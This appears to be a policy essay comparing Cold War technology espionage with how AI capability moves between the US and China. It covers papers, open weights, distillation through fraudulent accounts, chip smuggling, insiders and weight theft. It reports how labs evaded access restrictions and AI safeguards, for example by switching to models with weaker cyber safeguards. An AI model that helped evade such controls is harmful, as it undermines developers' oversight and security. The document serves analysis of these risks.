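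The working paper estimated a much larger effect in electronics, where the productivity gap with West Germany was 416 percent in 1989 and would have been 562 percent without espionage. But if the calculation multiplies an average effect by the amount of information received, it will show the largest benefit in the industry that received the most, whether or not its engineers used the information well. Even with 100,000 items, East German electronics remained only about a fifth as productive as West German electronics.

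Most of the gains across industry came from relatively few high-quality items, and the gains were larger in industries closer to the West German level. That is what one would expect if gains depended on an industry's ability to absorb technology. An engineer who can almost make a product may need only one missing detail, while one who is far behind has to learn everything that leads up to it.

Milan Quentel, an economist working with Glitz on the same archive, told a Hoover Institution seminar in 2024 that the top 5 percent of spies supplied about 60 to 70 percent of the high-value information. Spies delivered more and better material after changing employers. Economic spies recruited as students delivered worse material than those recruited later, perhaps because it was hard to predict which students would end up in useful jobs. The research was still in progress, but it suggests that access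 to the right project mattered more than the number of documents.

The Stasi's index covers what informants delivered, some of which may not have been secret. The most productive source, code-named FROEBEL, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent home 5,344 items between 1982 and 1989. That is about two a day, so he was probably sending a lot of published material. The study is therefore good evidence that a state collection programme can help industry, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from secrets. It also measures industrial productivity, which may have little to do with the quality of weapons.

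### What copying cost

Macrakis took a less favourable view in *Seduced by Secrets*, her history of the Stasi's technical espionage. She found that almost half of the Stasi's agents in the West were stealing scientific and technical secrets, and that they were good at it. Hans Rehder, a West German physicist at the electronics firms Telefunken and AEG, sold documents for 28 years without getting caught. By 1961 the Stasi valued them at four to five million West German marks. But Macrakis concluded that the effort faltered when East German industry had to use what the spies obtained. She blamed the weak economy and also the Stasi itself, whose officers became so absorbed in running agents and catching spies that they lost sight of the original purpose.

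In *The Seductions of Snooping*, a Harvard Magazine article about the book, Gudrais (2008) reported Macrakis's view that East Germany would have done better to invest in innovation. In fast-moving fields, she wrote, a scientific establishment that relies on cloned technology "can never be a leader". Glitz and Meyersson, in their working paper, called the programme a success. They disagree with Macrakis partly because they asked whether East Germany was better off than it would have been without spying, while she asked whether it could overtake the West. Both can be right. OODA Loop, a security news site, quotes Meyersson describing espionage as a way to keep up but not "a strategy to become a world leader".

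Glitz and Meyersson found that East German industries applied for fewer patents when they received more stolen information. The drop in patents may overstate the damage to domestic research, since an engineer who spends a year copying a Siemens circuit has done research of a kind but has nothing new to patent. Still, the finding supports the Soviet engineers who told Alexander that copying had held back their own projects. It also means that a ministry's estimate of the research costs it had saved was incomplete, because it left out what the engineers might have invented.

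Macdonald (1993), in *Nothing either good or bad*, described industrial espionage as an ineffective form of technology transfer. Glitz and Meyersson's results are hard to reconcile with that as a general claim. They fit better with a narrower one, that most stolen items are useless and a few are valuable. Macdonald also made a separate argument, that measures against espionage can damage personal and informal exchange among researchers, which he considered much more important for innovation than espionage. By that reasoning, a government that discouraged its scientists from talking to other researchers could slow its own research more than it hindered espionage.

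### Which channels gave usable technology?

Equipment that the Soviet Union could use as it was, such as the Western drydocks and propeller machines, was the easiest to absorb. Most of it came through legal trade and diversion. Those channels were less helpful to the chip industry, which had low yields.

Espionage was most useful where Soviet engineers already knew almost enough to build the technology themselves. In 1984 the American agencies rated the Soviet Union and the United States as essentially equal in radar overall, with the United States ahead in digital techniques. The stolen F-18 documents covered digital signal processing, among other things, so they filled a gap for engineers who could already build the rest of a fighter radar. This probably helps explain why a few documents could save five years, while samples of the latest memory chips did so little for East Germany.

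Open engineering reports, such as those on the American shuttle, could be useful for the same reason. Whether Soviet-bloc industry could use a document depended more on its content than on whether it was secret.

Weak absorption is therefore a good explanation for part of the Corson panel's finding. A scientific paper had to pass through more institutes and offices than a radar manual before it could affect a weapon. The same paper might have been far more useful to a country whose scientists and designers worked together, so the panel's evidence about theory partly reflected Soviet bureaucracy.

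Soviet-bloc industry's weak ability to absorb technology explains less well why most visits were harmless, since visiting scientists could take know-how home in their heads. The more likely reasons are that there were few visits and that the government screened them. Weak absorption also reduced the value of every channel, including espionage. It made open science look less harmful than stolen designs mainly because science needed more work before a factory could use it.

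## By which routes does AI capability pass between rivals today?

A company that builds a large AI model needs methods, data, computer chips and experienced people. It usually trains the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. In post-training, the company teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use software tools. The finished model is a file of learned numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. A rival can get the methods, data, chips, people or weights from abroad, and can also learn from a finished model by asking it questions and keeping the answers.

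Most of the public evidence is about the United States and China. Much of it dates from after 16 July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. The model beat the best American models then on sale in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) run by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within a week the White House had accused Moonshot of copying from an American model and using banned chips.

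### Papers and code

Published methods are the easiest route to document, because developers usually cite what they reuse. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and companies in both countries have built on it since.

Some methods have passed between American and Chinese labs more than once. In 2017, OpenAI researchers published PPO, an algorithm that trains a model by rewarding good answers. PPO uses a second model to predict how well each answer will score, then compares the actual score with the prediction. In 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published GRPO, a variant that doesn't need the second model. Instead, the model being trained answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average. If three of eight answers to a maths problem are right, training makes answers like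 those three more likely and answers like the other five less likely. DeepSeek used GRPO for its reasoning model R1, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle then used it for its own models.

Moonshot did something similar with Muon, a training method that the American researcher Keller Jordan posted online in 2024. Its engineers worked out how to use Muon on much larger models, published what they learned and trained Kimi K2 with a modified version of it.

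These cases show that developers reused the methods, but not how much they gained from doing so. Without reading about GRPO, a lab might have found within a month another way to save the same computing power, or might never have found one.

China now also produces a large share of the research. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment analysis of a sample of authors from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a major AI conference, which found that 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. A count of authors at one conference can't show who wrote the papers that matter most for large models, but it makes it unlikely that published knowledge flows mainly in one direction.

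The leading American companies publish much less about how they train models than they used to. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, and gave competition and safety as the reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some strategically important papers by six months. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. DeepSeek, by contrast, published the size and design of its V3 model, the number of chips it used and the cost of the final training run. American companies still publish a good deal about safety tests and what their models can do, but that information is less useful to somebody trying to build a model.

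### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Recipients get a finished capability all at once and can adapt it without the developer's knowledge. They usually don't get the training data or the experience of training the model, so they may not be able to build its successor.

The developer also can't take the weights back. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, argued that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies that can filter requests or check who their customers are, and that releasing the weights of a model as strong as K3 would completely change this. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but his point about control holds regardless. Hardware still limits who can use K3, because it has 2.8 trillion weights and few people own enough chips to run a model that large.

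The best-documented recent flow is from China to the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the American company Cursor used Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, and that the delivery company DoorDash gave lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model, Inkling. Price explains much of the appeal. Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) of K3's output, while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable. Z.ai charged $4.40 for GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek charged $0.87 for V4. One software executive told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that use of open-weight models had surged in the previous quarter because flagship models were too expensive.

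Open weights have also passed from the United States to China, including to its military. In a June 2024 paper, a group that included researchers from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama. The paper is good evidence that a rival's military researchers will use an American model if they can download it, but much weaker evidence of a military gain, since the Llama model they used was small and already out of date.

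The evidence for this route is strong, because users often say which model they started from. The American government has declined to treat it as theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, defended open models in the same July 2026 post in which he accused Moonshot of stealing.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, then trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. If the strong model shows its reasoning, the weaker one can learn the steps as well as the conclusions. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about covertly distilling another company's model, against its terms of service and often from a country where the company doesn't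 sell.

Three American companies described such campaigns in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, and Google's threat researchers documented similar attempts on its Gemini models. Anthropic published the most detailed statement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

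The numbers then grew quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them. The last column below shows each count divided by the number of days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
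| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so comparing them directly can be misleading. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. However, the two weeks Anthropic reported for DeepSeek may have been its busiest.

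The figure for Alibaba is far larger than the one Anthropic gave three months earlier. In a letter of 10 June seen by Reuters, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If both counts are right, Alibaba averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July, unless Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. That rate is possible, since Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

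The counts of exchanges measure how heavily these companies used Claude, but they are only a rough guide to how much the companies' models learned from it, because an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic wrote that Zhipu used most of some 3 million exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. It also said that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's. Anthropic said Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but did not report how many.

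Some of the use was engineering work rather than distillation. Anthropic reported that Alibaba used Claude to help develop the internal systems on which it builds models and to advance its research on model design. SenseTime, a Chinese company better known for image recognition, used Claude to write software for its training data and monitor training runs. This may become an important route of its own as models improve, and hiding a model's reasoning would do little to block it, because the user wants the finished code.

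The American government made broader claims. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint warning about the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, StepFun and five that were also on Anthropic's list. They wrote that the campaigns had gone on since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

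The advisory supports Anthropic's claim that the campaigns took place, although the agencies may have relied partly on records from the same companies. Some of its details are less convincing. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to use.

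The claim about Kimi K3 also has a timing problem. The agencies wrote that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, but Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, and K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot could hardly have pretrained a model of that size in the time between, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last part of K3's training. They may still have mattered, because companies teach reasoning and tool use late in training. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign is mostly about older Opus models.

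### How China and the companies replied

China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusations on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that there was no evidence for them. It also pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases, and said that Chinese models already led the world in some respects. The short interval is a good reply to the claim about Fable 5, but it doesn't address the claim that Chinese labs had been collecting answers from older American models for more than a year.

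The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Thinking Machines trained its own model on the outputs of Kimi K2.5, which supports the claim. But Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.5, whereas Anthropic says the Chinese labs used fraudulent accounts.

The companies have said much less. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. The state-run Global Times then published a defence by Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that he called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of Claude's conversations from resellers and training on them.

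Chinese labs have very likely distilled American models on a large scale. Three American companies have reported it, and Anthropic's report is specific about who did it, when and how often. But outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs or check how it linked user accounts to companies, and it competes with the labs it accuses. Anthropic also wrote that in its own experiments distillation gave a significant improvement with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, which suggests that the labs could have gained a lot.

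### Chips

A developer needs many chips to train a large model or serve it to many customers, though buying chips doesn't give it the methods or skill to do so. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has never stopped all sales. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, made the H800 to comply with the first rules, and the US government restricted that chip too a year later.

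DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which it probably bought legally. It put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. The NSA, CISA and the FBI called the figure misleading because it also left out the true cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained by distillation. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

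In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The plea is strong evidence about one scheme, but the total amount of smuggling is much harder to know. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be enough for nearly 70 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek described, and the low estimate would be almost enough for five.

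The accusation against Moonshot was more specific but less well supported. Kratsios wrote that the company had acquired restricted servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Thailand, according to Quartz (2026). He made the allegation on behalf of the White House in a social media post, which is much weaker evidence than a conviction.

A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia. American export rules applied mainly to where a chip went, and much less to who used it over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use. Renting makes estimates of smuggling less useful than they look, because a company that can lease a large cluster in Malaysia has less need to smuggle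 chips.

### Insiders and hiring

An employee can take documents that no customer could get by questioning a model. The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he copied confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. During that time he was secretly dealing with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded.

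The evidence that Ding took the files is strong, because a jury heard it and the defence could challenge it. The jury also convicted him of economic espionage, which means it thought he intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government. The conviction doesn't show that anyone in China built a working system from the files. Much of the material might have been hard to apply, because Google's designs are for its own chips, which it doesn't sell to Chinese companies.

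American companies worry about losing secrets to one another as well as to China. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. An accusation in a lawsuit is weaker evidence of theft than a conviction.

Hiring is usually legal, and a new employee brings skill that can't be copied into a file. In 2025 Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, left to lead AI research at ByteDance. In December of that year Tencent, another of China's largest technology companies, named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. What each man taught his new colleagues isn't public, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

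But Chinese labs don't depend entirely on returning researchers. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and that quarter may have been unusually important. Researchers also move to the United States, where many of those at leading companies took their first degrees in China.

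### Stolen weights

A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have the trained model without paying to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 distinct ways an attacker might steal weights. They defined five levels of security, each likely to stop a more capable attacker than the last. No company could then reach the highest level, meant to withstand the best-resourced states, and they thought doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Their study is good evidence that theft is possible, but it doesn't estimate how often theft has happened.

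There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a rival state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. Some weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In early 2024 the French company Mistral acknowledged that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal message forum in 2023 but had not reached the systems where the company kept its models.

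The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has occurred. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and an owner who does notice has reasons to keep quiet. The distillation campaigns are better evidence, at least for the companies involved. If Alibaba had possessed Claude's weights, it would not have needed thousands of fraudulent accounts to ask Claude millions of questions a day. But an intelligence service might steal a model and not share it with such a company, so this doesn't rule out theft by the Chinese state.

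### How far behind are the followers?

Analysts usually express the gap in months, by working out how long ago the leaders first matched the follower's current best score on a set of tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In an earlier version of that comparison, it estimated three months.

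The average lags of four and seven months don't conflict, even though the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, because the two averages cover different periods. The seven-month average includes 2023, when Chinese labs were further behind.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

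The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results probably better reflect the gap a user would notice on unfamiliar work.

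| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models, April 2026 | about 8 |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open and closed models | 4–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 |
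| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 |

A single number also hides differences between skills. Kimi K3 was close to the American leaders in general rankings when it came out, but it was much worse at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most capable American models gained full control of the target with an average of 20 of the flaws, and K3 with none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which four closed models had done before it.

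The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so they were comparing what the models could do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Three months later, in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, more than their average lag across all skills.

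### Which routes explain the size of the gap?

Nobody has published a credible estimate of how much each route has narrowed the gap. EconoTimes notes that the accusations of September 2026 don't quantify what distillation contributed to China's AI sector. The NSA, CISA and the FBI inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the six companies' work. But a company might use distillation heavily because it is cheap, even if it could have managed without it.

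Some independent observers think distillation contributed little to K3. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that it had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He credited good work on known areas such as data, design and scale. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. Their view fits K3's first place in front-end coding, since a model that only imitated others would be unlikely to beat them all. However, a lab can copy a stronger model's answers and then improve on them with its own training, so first place in one skill doesn't rule out a large contribution from distillation.

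The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. If American companies stop their models from giving detailed help with attacks, a lab that relies on those models' answers will have little to copy about hacking. Anthropic's report on Zhipu partly supports this. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity, gave up because of the safeguards and turned to two other American models whose safeguards it judged weaker. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into coding, or have lacked the chips to train for both.

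The routes also substitute for one another, so any percentages assigned to them would be hard to interpret. Distillation and published methods like GRPO both save computing power, which matters more to a company that can't buy the best chips. If Washington had allowed unlimited chip sales, Chinese labs might have distilled less and still ended up with models about as good.

Anthropic's new safeguards may now be providing a better test of how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in October that the safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, Chinese models trained since then should fall further behind over the following months, at least in the skills that labs had been copying from Claude. The test is imperfect because the labs still have the answers they collected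 earlier and can try distilling other American models.

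## What does the Soviet record imply about publication and espionage in AI?

Nobody has measured how much publication and espionage each add to AI development in China, but the Soviet record offers some indirect evidence. It gives good support for guarding machines and designs, but weaker support for the idea that publishing is harmless. Soviet weapons makers got little from scientific papers partly for reasons peculiar to the Soviet Union.

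### What carries over

Western governments probably controlled about 70 percent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials valued most. The VPK mostly asked for applied technology and engineering, and seldom for basic science. Soviet buyers went to great trouble to get chipmaking machines.

Chip-making machines are the closest modern parallel. China has several hundred deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, an older kind of tool that prints circuits onto silicon. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) estimates that these machines could almost certainly print millions of high-end dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) in 2026 for Huawei to package into AI chips. The paper argues that the United States and its allies should restrict repairs and upgrades as well as new sales.

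In the Toshiba case, the suppliers kept adjusting the propeller-milling machines' software at the Soviet site, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. A buyer who needs that kind of help can lose it even after buying the machine.

The Corson panel's concern about know-how also applies to AI. The 2025 article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that a confidentiality agreement may stop a researcher from disclosing a particular design, but not from using general skill in the next job.

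### What does not carry over

The biggest difference between the Soviet Union and China is in how well they absorb foreign technology. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, argue that the Soviet Union fell behind because its economy could not absorb foreign technology, not because it lacked access to it. They write that Chinese firms are both getting banned technology and innovating with it. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) drew a similar contrast from the CIA's 1982 report.

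Lind and Mastanduno are right about absorption but overstate Soviet access, since Soviet collectors fully or partly met only about a third of their requirements each year. A Hoover Institution paper is more cautious than they are about China, describing Chinese firms as generally better than Soviet ones at using American technology but still held back by similar organisational problems. In AI, at least, Chinese labs have quickly reused and improved published methods, which suggests that those problems are not severe.

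Judgements about a country's ability to absorb technology can go out of date. According to the National Academies, the Corson panel noted in 1982 that American policy was to help China modernise its industry, and that China was generally thought to be little able to transfer such technology to its armed forces.

The path from paper to product is also much shorter in AI. A new idea in Soviet science often had to pass through four organisations before it reached a weapon. In an AI company, the same small team may read a paper, write the code and try the method on the next model. Keller Jordan posted Muon online, and within about a year Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 with a version of it. The Corson panel was less worried about theory because Soviet designers were slow and conservative, but that reason does not apply to AI.

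AI papers can also contain more of what the panel called the "recipe", because much of the know-how in AI is code, which a researcher can publish alongside the paper. Some of the other know-how is very short. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said that a valuable algorithmic secret (an unpublished insight into how to design or train a model) may be a single sentence. She added that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads from one company to another.

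The low Soviet figures for open science left out most of what engineers read for themselves. AI developers' use of published work is easier to trace, since they usually cite the methods they reuse. But a citation doesn't show how much time the method saved, and a company that stops publishing also stops citing. A low count of losses through publication would therefore be weak evidence that little was lost, as it was in 1982.

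### A paper, a weights file and a shipment of chips

The Corson panel's four steps help to separate cases that people often lump together as "technology transfer".

| Step | Published training method | Stolen weights file | Diverted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Reading, which breaks no rule | Hacking or a dishonest employee; the owner may never notice | Front companies and false paperwork, which investigators can sometimes trace |
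| Transfer | Everyone gets it at once | A perfect copy of a file of several terabytes | A fixed number of chips |
| Absorption | Engineers must make it work with their own data and chips | Little work to run the model, much more to build its successor | The chips work as sold, but need power, networking and software |
| Military gain | Indirect and hard to trace | Possible at once, if the model has military uses | Depends on what the owner trains or runs |

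The more resources a lab already has, the more it gains from a published method. Suppose a method cuts the computing needed for training by 20 percent. A lab with 10,000 chips gains the equivalent of 2,500 more, while a lab with 100 chips gains the equivalent of only 25. Publication therefore helps strong competitors most, and the Soviet computer industry was not a strong competitor.

A stolen weights file has no real Soviet equivalent. The new owner can use it as it is, as with the Western drydocks, but can also duplicate it for the price of storage, without manufacturing anything. Soviet engineers who copied a chip still had to manufacture it, and their factories might throw away nineteen out of every twenty chips they made.

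Stolen weights have limited value. The thief needs chips to run the model, and the model becomes outdated as leading developers release better ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants much tighter security, conceded in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not help China much. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he worried more about the theft of a future model that could do AI research itself. Whoever stole such a model would also get something close to the engineers who could design the next one, which a Soviet ministry did not get when it stole a radar.

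Diverted chips most resemble the Soviet cases. A smuggler can't copy them, so each shipment adds a limited amount of computing power, and officials can count or seize the chips. Stolen chip designs are less useful. Toner pointed out that a thief can do little with them without an advanced factory, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs most of those factories. The thief's limited ability to use the stolen technology may therefore still protect the owner of a chip design.

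### Where distillation fits

Of the Soviet methods, distillation is closest to copying a purchased device. The Soviet engineers who copied an Intel microprocessor could buy or divert a sample, see what it did and build their own version. A lab that distills Claude gets answers from a product on sale and trains its own model to give similar answers. The false accounts used to get those answers serve the same purpose as the Soviets' front companies.

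Officials and reporters have not settled on a name for this, which recalls the confusion over categories in 1982. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) called it espionage. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called it theft of intellectual property. Toner said that the conduct reported by the three companies breached their terms of service. A future table of "AI espionage" could include millions of ordinary questions to a chatbot, just as the KGB's totals included conference papers.

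A sample chip showed Soviet engineers its circuit but not how the factory made it. Distillation gives the copier one of the things needed to make a model, because the original model's answers can serve directly as training data. But it captures less of the product itself than a sample chip did: Toner told the senators that distillation can't reproduce a whole model, and Michael Kratsios wrote in April 2026 that foreign copies did not match the full capabilities of the originals.

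Soviet-bloc engineers who copied IBM's computers also depended on IBM's timetable, and a lab that relied entirely on distillation would have the same problem. That dependence might not last. The think tank CNAS (2026) argued that Chinese developers keep the gains from each round of distillation just as models are starting to speed up AI research, and noted that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If so, a lab could begin by copying and need to copy less with each generation.

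### Why a channel's share says little about restricting it

Even if everyone agreed that distillation had supplied 40 percent of some capability, it would be unclear how much stopping distillation would delay the people using it.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) provides a simple model in which a rival can get a capability by several independent routes, each with a constant rate of success per year. The average wait is one divided by the sum of the rates. A route's share is its own rate divided by that sum, which is the chance that it succeeds first.

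Take a route with a 40 percent share. The rates below are invented.

| | Slow rival | Fast rival |
|---|---|---|
| Total rate of success per year | 1 | 4 |
| Average wait with every route open | 12 months | 3 months |
| Average wait with the route closed | 20 months | 5 months |
| Delay | 8 months | 2 months |

The share is the same in both columns, but the slow rival's delay is four times as long. Both delays assume that the rival doesn't respond. If the slow rival moved its effort elsewhere and recovered half of the lost rate, its delay would fall from eight months to three.

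The National Academies' Corson panel expected this kind of response. It wrote that even perfect American controls would close only one of many channels, and that tighter rules at home would make third countries more attractive targets. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that controls on hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI.

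The error can also go in the opposite direction. Commey's rates can be added together only if each route is enough by itself. But a lab needs methods, engineers and chips, so its progress depends on whichever is scarcest. If a lab has good methods and engineers but too few chips, one diverted shipment of chips might matter far more than that shipment's share of past transfers suggests. Similarly, the bearing grinders that the Soviet Union bought for missile guidance were a tiny part of its trade with the West.

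Restrictions also delay people other than the rival. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model after about 1.05 years on average, while ordinary defenders take 1.43 years because they can't steal, distill or buy through intermediaries as easily. After a year, 61 percent of the adversaries would have a substitute, but only 50 percent of the defenders would. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, and doesn't conclude that release is always better. Small-time criminals have few other ways to get such a model, so releasing its weights could give them nearly all of its harmful uses at once.

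The harm that restrictions do to a country's own research is harder to model. The Corson panel feared that restrictions would slow the correction of errors and drive the best students out of the most important fields. Wagner and Simon (2026) add a harm that was smaller in 1982. They argue in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* that because China is now at the cutting edge in many fields, cutting scientific ties also stops Americans from seeing what Chinese researchers are doing.

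### The Corson panel's conditions applied to AI

The Corson panel set four conditions for restricting university research: the technology was developing rapidly and had a short path to application; it had direct military uses or involved dual-use production techniques; it would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military gain; and it was available only from the United States or equally secure friendly countries.

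The National Academies' report gave examples of research that did not qualify. Monoclonal antibodies, a new medical technology, were moving quickly into use but offered no significant military advance. Aerodynamics mattered to weapons, but the field was mature, so a new result was unlikely to help the Soviets soon. The panel's main borderline case was part of microelectronics.

AI training methods clearly meet the condition about speed. They are also dual-use production techniques, but the military benefit of any one method is much less certain. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, the Jamestown Foundation reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that military and public-security applications were using models built partly by distilling Western ones. This suggests that AI can reach military users quickly, though the papers are better evidence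 of what researchers are attempting than of military gains.

Most published AI research does not meet the condition that only the United States has the information. In 1982, more scientific information flowed from the United States to the Soviet Union than the other way. But Chinese labs now publish methods that American labs adopt, so an American ban on a paper might only change who publishes the idea first.

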